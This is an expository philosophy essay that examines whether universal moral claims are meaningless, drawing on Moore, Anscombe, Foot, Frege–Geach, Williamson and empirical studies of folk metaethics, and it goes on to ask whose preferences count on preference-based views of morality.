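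Moore's argument does not show that goodness is simple. A correct definition may not be obvious, so a question can seem open to someone who understands the words but hasn't thought hard enough. Two expressions can also differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. So goodness might be the property of being preferred, or some other natural property, even if no dictionary defines "good" that way.

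The question "I prefer this, but is it good?" makes sense to most people, so they must not be using "good" to mean "what I prefer". This counts against using that definition to charge that talk of universal morals is meaningless. A defender of the preference view can still say that being good consists in being preferred, but that is a claim about what goodness is, and it can't show that people who reject it are talking nonsense.

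### Words that outlived their lawgiver

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1958) admitted that she had no idea how to define "justice", but she still thought it beyond argument that punishing a man for something he clearly did not do is unjust. She objected to one particular use of "ought", on historical grounds.

Anscombe thought the ordinary use of "ought" was harmless. A machine ought to have oil because it runs badly without it. But "ought" has also acquired a special "moral" sense that implies an absolute verdict on an action, like a guilty verdict in court. She traced this sense to Christianity, which derived its ethics from the Torah and taught that God's law requires people to be virtuous. Later philosophers stopped believing in a divine lawgiver but kept the word and its force.

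Anscombe compared the moral "ought" to the word "criminal" in a society that still used it after abolishing and forgetting its criminal law and courts. A philosopher there might decide that the word got its sense from a special feeling. Anscombe thought Hume found the word "obligation" in much the same state. In her view, the moral "ought" had kept its psychological effect but no longer signified "a real concept at all". In *Anscombe on 'Ought'*, Pigden restates her charge as the claim that the word survives from a defunct conceptual scheme and no longer has any sense.

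Anscombe considered several replacements for the lawgiver and rejected them all:

- A society's norms can be dreadful.
- Making laws for oneself is absurd, like calling each of one's decisions a vote that one has won by one to nil.
- Anyone who looked to nature for laws might decide to eat the weak.
- A contract would bind only people who knew that they had entered it.
- The virtues could supply a norm for human beings, in the way that a full set of teeth is a norm, but a norm of this kind is not a law.

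Anscombe's history may explain why "ought" sounds so solemn, but a word's history does not fix what it means now. "Atom" comes from a Greek word meaning "uncuttable", and physicists kept using it after they had split atoms. In her list, Anscombe also assumes that a replacement must function as a law. A realist can say that "You ought not to torture him" reports a decisive reason against torturing him, and that this reason exists without anyone issuing it. Similarly, an engineer who reads that a bridge is unsafe has a reason to believe it, though nobody has commanded her to.

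Anscombe's argument doesn't help the preference view either. On her account, a moral law binding on everyone made sense to people who believed in God, so the idea is not meaningless in itself. She also wanted people to replace "morally wrong" with words such as "unjust" and "untruthful", which she was willing to treat as factual. A man who takes his grocer's potatoes and avoids paying for them is dishonest whatever he prefers. Her further point, that this will affect what he does only if he wants to commit or avoid injustice, is about motivation rather than meaning.

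### Moral words in arguments

Ayer's view that moral sentences only express feelings runs into trouble when people reason with them. Peter Geach made this objection in the 1960s, building on a point by the logician Gottlob Frege, and philosophers call it the Frege–Geach problem. Consider this argument:

1. If stealing is wrong, then paying a child to steal is wrong.
2. Stealing is wrong.
3. So paying a child to steal is wrong.

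A person can accept the first line without disapproving of stealing, so "stealing is wrong" does not express disapproval there. If all the words do in the second line is express disapproval, their meaning changes between the two lines, and the argument fails in the same way as this one: if his house is next to a bank, he can cash a cheque next door; his house is next to a bank (of the Thames); so he can cash a cheque next door. But the argument about stealing is plainly valid, so "stealing is wrong" must mean the same thing whether or not the speaker is asserting it.

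Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, treats this as one case of a general requirement. Speakers can combine almost any words of a language, as in "Four good nurses helped", so an account of what "good" means has to fit together with accounts of "four" and "nurses". He gives no credence to non-cognitivists who have not worked out how their account would do this. One non-cognitivist proposal is that the first line expresses disapproval of condemning theft while tolerating people who pay children to commit it. Anyone who accepts the first two lines but not the third then has attitudes that clash. Critics reply that a person who accepts the premises of a valid argument but rejects its conclusion has contradicted herself, and that clashing attitudes are not the same as a contradiction.

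Fact-stating versions of the preference view don't have this problem. "If the townspeople condemn stealing, then they condemn paying a child to steal" is an ordinary conditional, and the argument that uses it is valid.

Anscombe would not have accepted the argument about stealing as proof that "wrong" has content. She pointed out that "All men are φ, and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is φ" looks valid, although "φ" is a placeholder with no meaning of its own. She thought that arguments containing "morally ought" look valid for the same reason. She is right that the form of an argument proves little about whether its words have meaning. "If borogoves are mimsy, then toves are mimsy, and borogoves are mimsy, so toves are mimsy" is valid in form, although Lewis Carroll made up the words "borogoves", "toves" and "mimsy".

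But people can give reasons for accepting or rejecting a claim that something is "wrong", which nobody could do for a claim that something is "mimsy". A person who rejects the conclusion about paying the child has to decide whether to reject the first line or the second. She might say that theft is sometimes justified, or that an adult who uses a child to steal bread for a starving family has done nothing wrong. Each answer commits her to further judgments, which other people can follow and dispute.

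### Reasons that nobody can understand

The charge is more plausible when it concerns categorical reasons. Philippa Foot's 1972 paper, *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, began from Kant's distinction between hypothetical and categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative is a command about how to get something people want or might want, while a categorical one applies to people regardless of what they want. Kant thought morality consists of categorical imperatives, and Foot denied it.

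Foot mainly compared morality with etiquette. *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"* (Hauptli, 2013) describes her example, the rule that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule applies even to a man who thinks it is silly and does not care about etiquette, but he may be right that he has no reason to follow it. So a "should" can apply to someone regardless of what he wants without giving him a reason to act.

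Foot then asked what more a moral "should" has. It doesn't physically compel anyone, and people believe it applies even when there is no penalty for ignoring it. She suggested that the idea of an inescapable moral demand might be "really no thought at all but only the reflection of our feelings". A person can feel as if she is falling without believing she is moving. Likewise, she may feel she has to do something without any belief about what "has to" means here.

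Foot concluded, more moderately, that moral judgments have no better claim to be categorical imperatives than statements about etiquette, and that an amoral man may deny that he has any reason to care about morality. She did not think this would undermine morality. Her example was the people of Leningrad, who held out against the German siege only because they happened to share a loyalty, and who were not discouraged by the fact that they might not have shared it. Foot later abandoned the position.

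Her example of etiquette makes sense of one kind of universal moral rule, since a rule against cruelty could apply to everyone, as the rule about invitations does. The only doubt is whether such a rule also gives everyone a reason to follow it.

Lance Bush, a present-day critic of moral realism, argues that every version of realism is trivial, false or unintelligible. If realists identify moral facts with facts about wellbeing, he grants that such facts exist but sees no practical difference in calling them moral. If realists add that these facts give people reasons regardless of what they want, he suspects that this further claim is unintelligible, because its defenders cannot say what it means.

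In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit called the concept of a reason indefinable and said that people must learn it by thinking thoughts that contain it, such as the thought that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony. This example is not ideal because nearly everyone hates agony, so someone might accept the thought merely out of hatred for it and never form the idea of a reason that doesn't depend on that hatred.

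Cases in which someone seems to have a reason that doesn't depend on what he wants are more helpful. One man is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays, so he would choose it over a pinprick on another day. Most people think he is making a mistake, even though they know his choice doesn't conflict with anything he wants. An even clearer case is the patient who understands his lung scan and still concludes that he is healthy. The scan counts in favour of a belief he would rather not have. Realists say that the other man's future agony counts in favour of choosing the pinprick in the same way. Perhaps they are wrong, and nothing counts in favour of an action except in relation to what someone wants. But anyone who understands the claim about the scan roughly understands the claim about the pinprick.

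David Copp raised another difficulty for Parfit's position in *A Semantic Challenge to Non-Realist Cognitivism* (2018). To avoid the charge that moral properties would be strange, Parfit held that truths about reasons do not require anything to exist in the world. Copp objected that this leaves Parfit without a substantive account of what sentences about reasons mean. Saying that "Agony gives us a reason" is true if and only if agony gives us a reason does not help, because we could say the same of any sentence. If "reason" does not stand for anything in the world, Parfit must explain what we mean when we say that agony gives us a reason.

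Realists who think that moral words stand for real properties have to answer Mackie's argument from queerness rather than Copp's challenge. A realist who makes moral properties less strange by making them less real may therefore find it harder to say what moral sentences mean.

### Talk that contradicts itself

Sayre-McCord's *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry* discusses Don Loeb's moral incoherentism, a charge based on how people actually talk. Loeb suspects that careful research would find that some people use moral words to state facts and others do not, and that some use them in a way that commits them both to there being objective moral facts and to there being none. If so, he thinks, moral talk is not about anything. Surveys and experiments could test whether usage is really so mixed, but we can ask whether Loeb's conclusion would follow if it were.

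Sayre-McCord answers with an analogy. Suppose someone argues that God exists because God is love and mystery, and love exists and is a mystery. An agnostic who wonders whether there is an all-powerful creator will reply that this changes the subject. If research proved that most people today mean only love and mystery when they say "God", the agnostic would need new words for his question, but he would be no closer to an answer and would have no reason to think the question had been confused. In the same way, a person could still ask whether cruelty is wrong whatever anyone prefers, even if most people used "wrong" for something else.

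Sayre-McCord concedes that if nobody else seems to be asking my question, I have some reason to suspect that I am confused, because people learn to think and talk from one another. His reply is therefore strongest if at least a fair number of people use moral words as realists believe they do.

He also points out that Loeb's proposal combines two possibilities. Moral words might express a self-contradictory concept, like "round square", or they might express no concept at all. "Round square" is meaningful, and we know that there are no round squares because we understand both words. If the concept of wrongness were like this, nothing would be wrong and error theory would be true, though for an unusual reason. Moral talk would be meaningless only if people used moral words so chaotically that the words expressed no concept, and it is hard to see how people could then follow one another's moral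 arguments as well as they do.

People can also repair a confused concept. Before Einstein, they assumed that whether two distant events were simultaneous didn't depend on who was measuring. Physicists found that no such absolute relation exists, and they kept the word "simultaneous" for a relation that depends on a frame of reference. Nobody concludes that earlier talk of simultaneous events was meaningless. A defender of the preference view could propose a similar change to "wrong", but would have to admit that it changes what the word means.

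### What moral words might stand for

Realists claim that moral words resist definition, but some also explain how those words could still refer to something. People could talk about water before they knew its chemistry because they drank it and washed in it. The Cornell realists, a group that includes Richard Boyd, think that "good" picks out a natural property in much the same way, through people's experience of what helps and harms them.

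Street objected to this view on the grounds that another community, with different attitudes, could have used "good" for a different natural property. Nothing independent of both communities' attitudes would then determine whose use was better. Williamson replies that both communities might still be stating truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. Only their choice of which property to call "good" would depend on their attitudes, and the same is true of every word.

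Williamson thinks that moral properties are easy to come by. In the theory of meaning that he favours, a predicate has an "intension", a function that gives, for each possible world, the set of things to which the predicate applies in that world. The intension of "nurse" picks out the nurses, and that of "wrong" picks out whatever is wrong. To have a property is just to be in the right set in each world where one has it. Williamson states the general principle in symbols:

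□∃Q□∀x(Qx ↔ B(x))

This means that for any predicate B there is necessarily a property Q that, in every possible world, belongs to exactly the things that are B. The principle also holds for moral predicates, and it does not require properties to be physical, to cause anything or to be special in any other way.

He adds that if two predicates apply to the same things in all possible worlds, they stand for one property. Suppose that torturing children for fun is necessarily wrong. Then wrongly torturing children for fun is the same property as torturing children for fun. On this view, the difference between moral and non-moral language is in how people think and speak, and the world contains no distinctively moral properties for Mackie to find strange.

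This is a good answer to people who assume that moral properties would have to be mysterious. It is a weaker answer to someone who doubts that "wrong" means anything, because the theory is about predicates that already have meanings, and a nonsense word like "mimsy" fits the grammar just as well. Williamson's default view is that moral words work like other words, and he puts the burden of proof on those who deny it. That seems reasonable, given how people reason with moral words.

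Even so, "wrong" could stand for a property that depends on preferences, such as frustrating what people want on reflection. Williamson believes in moral truths that are independent of minds, but he acknowledges that his semantic framework doesn't require them. His argument makes it easier to be a realist, but it doesn't show that the preference view is false.

In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) agrees that realism is easy to establish but argues that it does not settle what to do. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five. If properties are as plentiful as Williamson says, there is also a property that Clarke-Doane calls "oughtTwin", and we oughtTwin not to kill the one. A person who knows both facts still has to choose which to act on. She can't settle it by observing that she ought to do what she ought to do, since she also oughtTwin to do what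 she oughtTwin to do. Learning which of the two properties the English word "ought" refers to wouldn't help either.

Some realists will say that there is no gap here, because concluding that one ought to do something is the same as settling what to do. Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If "settling" is another fact, there is also a "settlingTwin" fact, and the problem returns. If it is a commitment rather than a fact, then an attitude ends the deliberation, as non-cognitivists have always said.

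Clarke-Doane's argument applies to any view on which moral claims state facts, so it affects the preference view too. Suppose that the right act is the one I would prefer on reflection. I could know which act that is and still wonder whether to do it. My deliberation ends when I form a preference or an intention, which is different from knowing a fact about my preferences. But the argument does not show that moral claims are meaningless. His example depends on our knowing that we ought to kill the one, and we could not know this if "we ought to kill the one" were meaningless.

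### Meaningless, false or no reason to act

Ayer's charge fails because it depends on a principle that cannot meet its own standard. The remaining complaint is that we have no evidence for moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone prefers. If that is right, we should not believe in such facts, and perhaps we should call claims about them false.

The demand for a definition doesn't show that moral claims are meaningless either, since many meaningful words can't be defined in simpler terms. But realists still have to say something about what moral claims imply, and when they answer that wrongness gives everyone a reason, the dispute becomes one about categorical reasons. Anscombe's charge supports at most the conclusion that moral claims are false, not that they are meaningless. If "morally ought" still implies the verdict of a divine judge, an atheist can understand it as well as a believer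 can, and should conclude that nobody morally ought to do anything. If it no longer implies this, the loss of the lawgiver doesn't matter.

The charge against categorical reasons is the most serious of the five, and Bush is right that realists have trouble explaining such reasons. But the charge is easier to defend as the claim that universal morals give an agent no reason to obey them unless the agent already cares. Foot's comparison with etiquette and Williams's argument both support that claim, and neither depends on what realists say being meaningless.

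If moral concepts contradict themselves, Loeb's charge also becomes a version of the claim that universal morals are false. Talk of universal morals would be meaningless only if moral words expressed no stable concept when most people used them, and whether they express one depends on how people use those words.

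## What do people mean when they call an act wrong?

Some defenders of the preference view say that "wrong", in ordinary use, means something about what people prefer. Many realists say that people who call an act wrong mean that it is wrong regardless of what anyone prefers. Both claims are about how people use words, so researchers can test them.

The answer matters to error theorists too. On the standard reading, Mackie needs ordinary moral talk to be about objective values, since otherwise the absence of such values would not make that talk untrue. Realists such as David McNaughton and David Brink argue that morality seems to people to be independent of their feelings, and that we should assume it is until someone shows otherwise. If morality does not seem that way to most people, the argument's first premise is false.

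### Moral claims beside facts and tastes

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements. Some were moral (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad). Others were about facts (Boston is further north than Los Angeles), conventions (wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong) or tastes (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and said whether it was true, false or an opinion.

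The experimenter then picked five statements, two of them moral, on which a student had a strong view, and told the student that somebody else disagreed. The student could reply that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither of them was mistaken, that the student might be mistaken, or something else. An answer scored 3, the most objective, if the student had called the statement true or false and thought that somebody had to be mistaken. It scored 1 if the student had called the statement an opinion and thought that neither had to be mistaken. Mixed answers scored 2.

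In a second experiment, Goodwin and Darley asked 76 students "can there be a correct answer as to whether this statement is true?" instead of having them choose between truth and opinion. The average scores were similar.

| Kind of statement | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Moral | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

Half of the responses to moral statements in the first experiment got the top score for objectivity, as did 70% in the second. These figures probably overstate how objective the students thought morality was in general, because the experimenter asked only about statements the students felt strongly about, and students with stronger feelings tended to treat the statements as more objective.

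Responses also differed widely between moral issues, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 68% of the students called it true that opening fire on a crowd is bad, and 54% called it true that racial discrimination is wrong. Only 2% called it true that abortion is permissible in the case described, although the students on average mildly agreed that it is. Only 13 of the 50 students treated all the moral statements alike, either all as true or false or all as opinions. The others seem to have had no single view about moral claims in general.

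### Disagreeing with a warrior tribe and with extraterrestrials

In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011) suspected that people look like objectivists only because researchers ask them about people like themselves. They compared this with asking Americans whether January is a winter month. If two Americans disagree, most people will think that one of them is wrong, but they will answer differently if one of the speakers is Australian.

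To test this, they told 223 students at Baruch College in New York about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and about another man who tests a new knife by stabbing a passerby. In each case a classmate thought the act wrong and someone else thought it permissible. For one group of students, the person who thought it permissible was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For a second group, it was a Mamilon, from an imaginary warrior tribe in the Amazon. For a third, it was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or friendship whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

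The students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The researchers found the same pattern, but weaker, among 151 students in Singapore.

A Pentar is much like the agents in the argument from possible minds, which reason well and do not care about cruelty, so the result bears on the view that right and wrong depend on what an agent cares about. It may support that view less than it seems to, because students disagreed widely about the Pentar and many must still have thought that somebody was wrong.

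A simpler explanation is that the students may have assumed that a creature so unlike us would not understand what stabbing does to a person, and so would not really be disagreeing with the classmate about the same act. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, tested this by varying whether the extraterrestrial could understand the harm, and in that study most of the relativism disappeared. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, consider this a convincing challenge to the earlier result.

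### What the questions measure

A more general problem is that realists call a moral truth objective when it holds whatever anyone thinks, not when "somebody must be mistaken." Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, points out that people who think moral truth depends on attitudes can also call moral statements true or false. The students in Goodwin and Darley's own first experiment can hardly have thought that conventions such as traffic rules hold whatever anyone thinks. Yet they called 55% of the statements about conventions true, compared with only 37% of the moral ones.

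The question about disagreement has the same weakness. Someone who accepts Firth's ideal-observer account will say that when two people disagree about stealing, one of them is mistaken. Goodwin and Darley would count that person as an objectivist, even though the account makes moral facts depend on attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Hopster, concludes that many of these studies test absolutism, the opposite of relativism, rather than objectivity.

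A more direct question is whether cruelty would still be wrong if everybody approved of it. But a person who answers "yes" may only be expressing her present hatred of cruelty, even in imaginary worlds where everybody approves of it. Someone who thinks that wrongness depends on preferences could therefore give the same answer.

Participants may also misunderstand what the researchers are asking. Goodwin and Darley asked their students to explain why the other person disagreed, and discarded 7 of 102 responses because the student had not taken the disagreement to be a moral one. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, reexamined 100 of those explanations. By Bush's count, only 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to different moral attitudes, 44% attributed it to something else, and 15% were unclear. One student, asked about firing into a crowd, suggested that the other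 person might be thinking of protecting people from a threat. A student who thinks this can say that neither person is mistaken without being a relativist.

The gap between 7% and 44% is so large that the two teams must have used very different standards, and other researchers might use others. But Bush and Moss also have a general reason to expect misunderstanding, since philosophy students often confuse these positions after weeks of teaching, and most survey participants get at most a paragraph of explanation. Moss (2017), in *Experimental Philosophy, Folk Metaethics and Qualitative Methods*, recommends interviews instead, which at least let a researcher ask people what they meant.

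Relying on students is another weakness. In *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016), Beebe and Sackris report that younger people attribute less objectivity to moral statements than older people do.

### Answers after some training

In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) tried to solve these problems by teaching people the distinctions first. They recruited 172 Americans, some online and some from the College of Charleston. They explained the difference between making a moral judgment and making a claim about the nature of morality, checked whether participants had understood, and excluded 55 for inattention, haste or poor answers.

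The remaining 117 people did several tasks about morality in general. They chose among descriptions of the main metaethical positions, picked a metaphor for moral facts, and said what morality is most like. They also considered a disagreement between two people from the same culture. Those who said that only one was right then considered a disagreement between people from different cultures, each of whom agreed with the majority at home. Participants who then said that both were right counted as cultural relativists, not realists. The 117 people also answered the same kind of question about particular claims, such as that men who violently punish their children are cruel.

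Most answers were anti-realist, meaning they implied that there are no moral facts independent of what people think. These made up 77% of answers on the general tasks and about 89% on the particular claims, ranging from 72% for the claim about violent punishment to 100% for a claim about a man who cheats on his wife out of boredom. Half the participants gave consistently anti-realist answers, and nobody gave consistently realist ones.

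When Pölzler and Wright ignored the follow-up question about different cultures and, like earlier researchers, counted everyone who had said "one is right" in the first case as a realist, realist answers to the particular claims rose from 11% to 40%. So some of what earlier studies counted as objectivism was probably cultural relativism.

Pölzler and Wright's own design may lean the other way, against realist answers. To give a realist answer about a disagreement, a participant had to choose "one is right" twice, each time from four options. Somebody answering at random would do this only about once in sixteen times. They reply that when they used the same tasks for scientific statements, most answers were realist. This is a good reply, since it shows that people will choose the realist answers when they think a subject is objective. But the sample was small and American, and the claims included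 nothing as extreme as murder or rape.

The results do not show that people think morality is a matter of preferences. In the task that came closest to asking this, 28% said morality is most like personal taste or preferences, and 46% said it is most like social conventions. In most of the other tasks, the options described moral facts as depending on what individuals or cultures *believe* to be wrong. This differs from what they prefer, because a man may believe his drinking is wrong and still prefer to keep drinking.

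### No settled meaning, or several

Participants' views were also much less stable than the overall figures suggest. More than half chose the metaphor of moral facts as "cultural inventions", but only 19% answered questions about disagreement as a cultural relativist would. When Pölzler and Wright described non-cognitivism in a few sentences, 30% chose it, yet only 3% said that morality is like exclamations such as "Yeah!". Of the 117 people, 18 favoured the same position in all four general tasks.

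Perhaps most people have no position on whether wrongness depends on attitudes. Lance Bush takes this view in *Schrödinger's Categories* (2023), a thesis on the indeterminacy of ordinary metaethics. People can count their change all their lives without any opinion on whether numbers exist. Similarly, they may call acts wrong, and argue about which acts are wrong, without meaning that wrongness does or doesn't depend on attitudes. They will pick an answer if a researcher makes them, but we can't infer from their answers what they meant before.

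Bush gives a related reason for doubt in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *Mapping metaethics (with Lance Bush)* (2023). If "wrong" means "wrong by my culture's standards", we need to know which culture counts when a person moves abroad, and whether 51% of a culture's members are enough to set the standard. A philosopher may have answers to these questions, but if ordinary speakers have none, it is odd to say that they had one particular group in mind.

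Pölzler and Wright reply that their participants paid attention, mostly understood the subject, and gave explanations that roughly matched their choices. That is evidence that people can form a view when someone explains the options, but not that they had the view beforehand. Pölzler and Wright themselves allow that people may develop definite intuitions about objectivity only as they reflect and learn.

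The philosopher Michael Gill offers an alternative: moral words have definite uses, but those uses vary. In *Meta-ethical variability, incoherence, and error*, he discusses the possibility that ordinary moral talk contains both fact-stating and expressive elements, with no good reason to treat either as the real one. Loeb, who first raised this possibility, thought that moral talk this mixed might not be about anything. But the mixture is harmless if the uses belong to different contexts. A father who shouts "That's wrong!" at a child pulling the cat's tail may only want the child to stop. On a jury, he may use "wrong" to state something he thinks the evidence supports, and as a tourist, he may use it for what the locals forbid.

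Gill's idea fits the finding that the same people answer differently about robbery and abortion, but it would be more convincing if we knew why they do. Researchers have suggested two explanations. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols argue that people treat agreement as evidence. If nearly everyone condemns robbery, that is some reason to think its wrongness holds for everyone, while lasting disagreement over abortion is some reason to doubt that there is a single answer.

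Moss and colleagues propose instead that people use such statements to signal how much disagreement they will tolerate. "There's no right answer about abortion" may be a way of saying "I won't fall out with you over this". In their experiments, participants thought relativists were more tolerant and better company, but thought objectivists were more serious about morality. When asked to answer so as to impress someone, participants changed their answers depending on whether that person agreed with them. But just telling them that such a person would evaluate them had no effect. The experiments therefore show that people know what impression these statements make, but not that people answer surveys as they do in order to make that impression. If they do, the surveys are better evidence of how people try to come across than of what they mean by "wrong".

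### Professional philosophers

Professional philosophers, who have far more training than Pölzler and Wright's participants, tend to disagree with them. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, a majority of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism.

This result is hard to compare with the others. The forum comment *I think there's enormous variation in what people mean by "moral realism"* questions whether we know how the philosophers understood the survey question. That doubt is reasonable, since many preference views count as realist on the weaker definition of realism. The question was also not about usage, so an error theorist who thinks everyone uses "wrong" as realists believe they do will still answer "anti-realism". Still, the survey suggests that training alone doesn't lead people to anti-realism, so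 we can't assume that Pölzler and Wright's participants arrived at what everyone would think after reflection.

### What usage can settle

Brink said that his appeal to common sense was about what people's moral thought and practice presuppose, not a prediction about a Gallup poll. This is a fair distinction, because people are often bad at describing the rules of language they follow. Loeb, too, wanted researchers to study how people think and speak, not just what they say about metaethics.

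The evidence from practice is also mixed. A woman who condemns a thief does not take it back when she learns that the thief approves of stealing. So she can't have meant that the theft went against the thief's own preferences, though she may have meant that it went against hers. But people rarely defer to experts on moral questions as they do on medical ones, which would be strange if they thought morality was a set of independent facts that some people know better than others.

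Even with a complete record of how people use "wrong", philosophers would have to choose which uses to explain. Sayre-McCord thinks metaethicists are trying to explain genuine moral thought, not every sentence containing "wrong". If most people turned out to use the word only for whatever their society punishes, he would conclude that fewer people think about morality than we supposed. This approach could let each side dismiss the speakers who don't fit its theory. Sayre-McCord answers that the two sides largely agree on the central cases, which their theories have to fit.

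How people use "wrong" matters to anyone who wants to say both that stealing is wrong and that wrongness depends on preferences. If the word always implied a demand that applies regardless of what anyone wants, that person would be changing its meaning. The studies so far give little support to the idea that it always does. But Hopster notes that, when he wrote, nobody had tested the more specific idea Mackie relied on, that moral words refer to something objectively prescriptive.

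What people mean by a word cannot show whether the thing it names exists. Hopster borrows an example from Joyce. Many people once believed in witches and used "witch" to mean a woman with magical powers, but that did not make such women any more likely to exist. So even if everyone used "wrong" as realists say they do, there might still be no independent moral facts. And such facts might still exist if everyone used "wrong" for what they themselves disliked, as Sayre-McCord's example of the agnostic showed.

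## Whose preferences count, and in what state?

If ordinary usage leaves open what "wrong" refers to, people who hold the preference view have to decide for themselves whose preferences count and what state those preferences must be in. The preferences could be those of the speaker, the person acting, a group or everyone. Their state matters because what a person wants now may differ from what he would like to want, what he would want if he knew more, and what he would want if his preferences were coherent.

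Suppose that Martin finds a wallet on a bus. It holds £200 and the owner's address, and nobody saw him pick it up. Martin is short of money and wants to keep it. His neighbour Ruth wants him to give it back, while his workmates think that finders are keepers. If present preferences are what count, the verdict depends on whose they are:

| Whose present preferences count | What Martin should do |
|---|---|
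| The speaker's | Return it, if Ruth is speaking; keep it, if a workmate is |
| Martin's, as the person acting | Keep it |
| His workmates' | Keep it |
| His town's, where most people want finders to return lost property | Return it |
| Everyone's | Return it, if the preferences for returning it outweigh the preferences for keeping it |

Each version has a difficulty. If the speaker's preferences count, Ruth and the workmate are both saying something true, and it is hard to see how they disagree. If a group's preferences count, we need to know which group, and Martin belongs to his town as much as to his workplace. If everyone's preferences count, we need some way to add them up.

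In *Preferences in their Place*, Lenman (2000) distinguishes two views. One is that value is relative to each agent, who should satisfy his or her own preferences. The other is that value depends on the preferences of all agents together. The second view is close to preference utilitarianism, and an argument for the first need not support it.

People can overlook the question of whose preferences count because moral sentences rarely mention anyone's. Harman gave the name "moral judgment relativism" to the view that all such sentences implicitly refer to the speaker, some other person or group, or certain standards. According to *Moral Relativism and Moral Realism* (1984), he applied it even to someone who thinks that "It would be wrong to do this" means "I would feel obliged not to do it if I were normal, impartial and fully informed". Firth's ideal observer is the same for every speaker,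 but this account refers to an improved version of whoever is speaking, so an improved Ruth and an improved workmate might still disagree about the wallet.

### Harman and the person acting

Harman's relativism concerns what he called "inner judgments", which he thought imply a motivating reason. These are judgments that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong *of him* to do it.

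In one example, Harman compares Hitler with Stalin. Suppose that nothing could have made Hitler feel remorse for killing innocent people, but that Stalin could have felt it. Then, Harman argues, we can say that it was wrong of Stalin to kill them, but not that it was wrong of Hitler. We can still call Hitler evil, because that judgment doesn't imply that he had a reason to stop.

Harman (1978) called a moral demand on an agent ultimate if no other moral demand on that agent, combined with the agent's situation, accounts for it. Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France, but both may be subject to the same ultimate demand to follow local law and custom. Harman's relativism is the stronger claim that people can be subject to different ultimate demands. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)*, he thought a moral demand applies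 to an agent only if the agent accepts it or rejects it merely out of ignorance. He also thought morality comes from people's agreements, plans and conventions.

So on Harman's account, even if Martin wants to pocket the £200, he ought to return the wallet if he is party to an understanding that people return what they find and relies on it when he loses something himself. But if a pickpocket rejects that understanding, and would still reject it if he knew more, it isn't wrong *of him* to keep the wallet, although Ruth may dislike him for it and call the police.

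Moral education is a problem for Harman's account. Parents tell a small child who doesn't yet care who owns what that it was wrong of her to take her brother's toy, partly to make her care. Harman could answer that they are speaking as if she already accepted the rule. That seems plausible for children, but it means people use inner judgments more widely than his account allows.

### Wanting to want

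Martin may also want the money but wish he were the kind of man who didn't. Lenman cites Harry Frankfurt's example of a heroin addict who desperately wants his next fix but does not value it at all. If we count everything people want as something they value, we lose this difference.

David Lewis (1999) proposed in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, that to value something is to desire to desire it. The addict desires the drug but would be glad to lose the desire, so he does not value the drug. Martin wants to want to return the wallet, so he values returning it even while he is tempted to keep it. If his second-order preference counts, he should return the wallet.

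But a second-order desire is still a desire, and it's not obvious why it should override a first-order one. Joe Carlsmith raises this question in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). His example is Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, but perhaps only because they approve of it. Suppose instead that Martin wants to return the wallet but wishes he didn't, because his workmates laugh at him for being soft. His second-order preference now favours keeping it. So something other than being second-order must make a preference worth following.

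### Wanting with the facts in view

A more promising idea is that Martin's preference is defective because he doesn't know enough. He assumes the owner is rich because the wallet is expensive. In fact, the wallet was a present to a hospital cleaner, and the £200 is her rent. If he knew this and pictured her searching the bus station, he would want to return it.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives examples of how ignorance can lead people to want things that would not benefit them, or not to want things that would. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, although he would love it.

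Brandt (1963), in *Moral Philosophy and The Analysis of Language*, called a person's preference rational if he would have it while in a normal frame of mind, with all the available relevant knowledge vividly before him, and making no logical mistake. Vividness matters because Martin already knows in a general way that people miss their wallets. Brandt thought that once someone knows what he would choose in this state, it makes no sense for him to ask whether the choice is rational.

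Brandt considered the objection that this tells people what is in their interest but not what their duty is. He answered that people also have preferences about which moral rules and laws their society should have. He suggested that asking about duty is very like asking which rules a rational person with normal altruism would support. But he admitted that the two kinds of preference can conflict. A fully informed Martin might prefer to keep this wallet and also support a rule against keeping wallets. So we can't get a single verdict even from his informed preferences until we decide whether to ask about the act or the rule.

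Brandt also considered the objection that any preference could survive full information. He replied that many preferences are logically possible but not possible for actual human beings. The timing of an event does not affect what it is like, he argued, so a person who sees clearly that he himself will experience it will not prefer a smaller good merely because it comes sooner. If Brandt was right, nobody who vividly understood his own future could be indifferent to agony on Tuesdays.

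This is less convincing when the good belongs to somebody else. Con artists often know a lot about their victims and rob them anyway. Brandt acknowledged that nobody yet had the systematic psychology needed to show which preferences all informed people must share.

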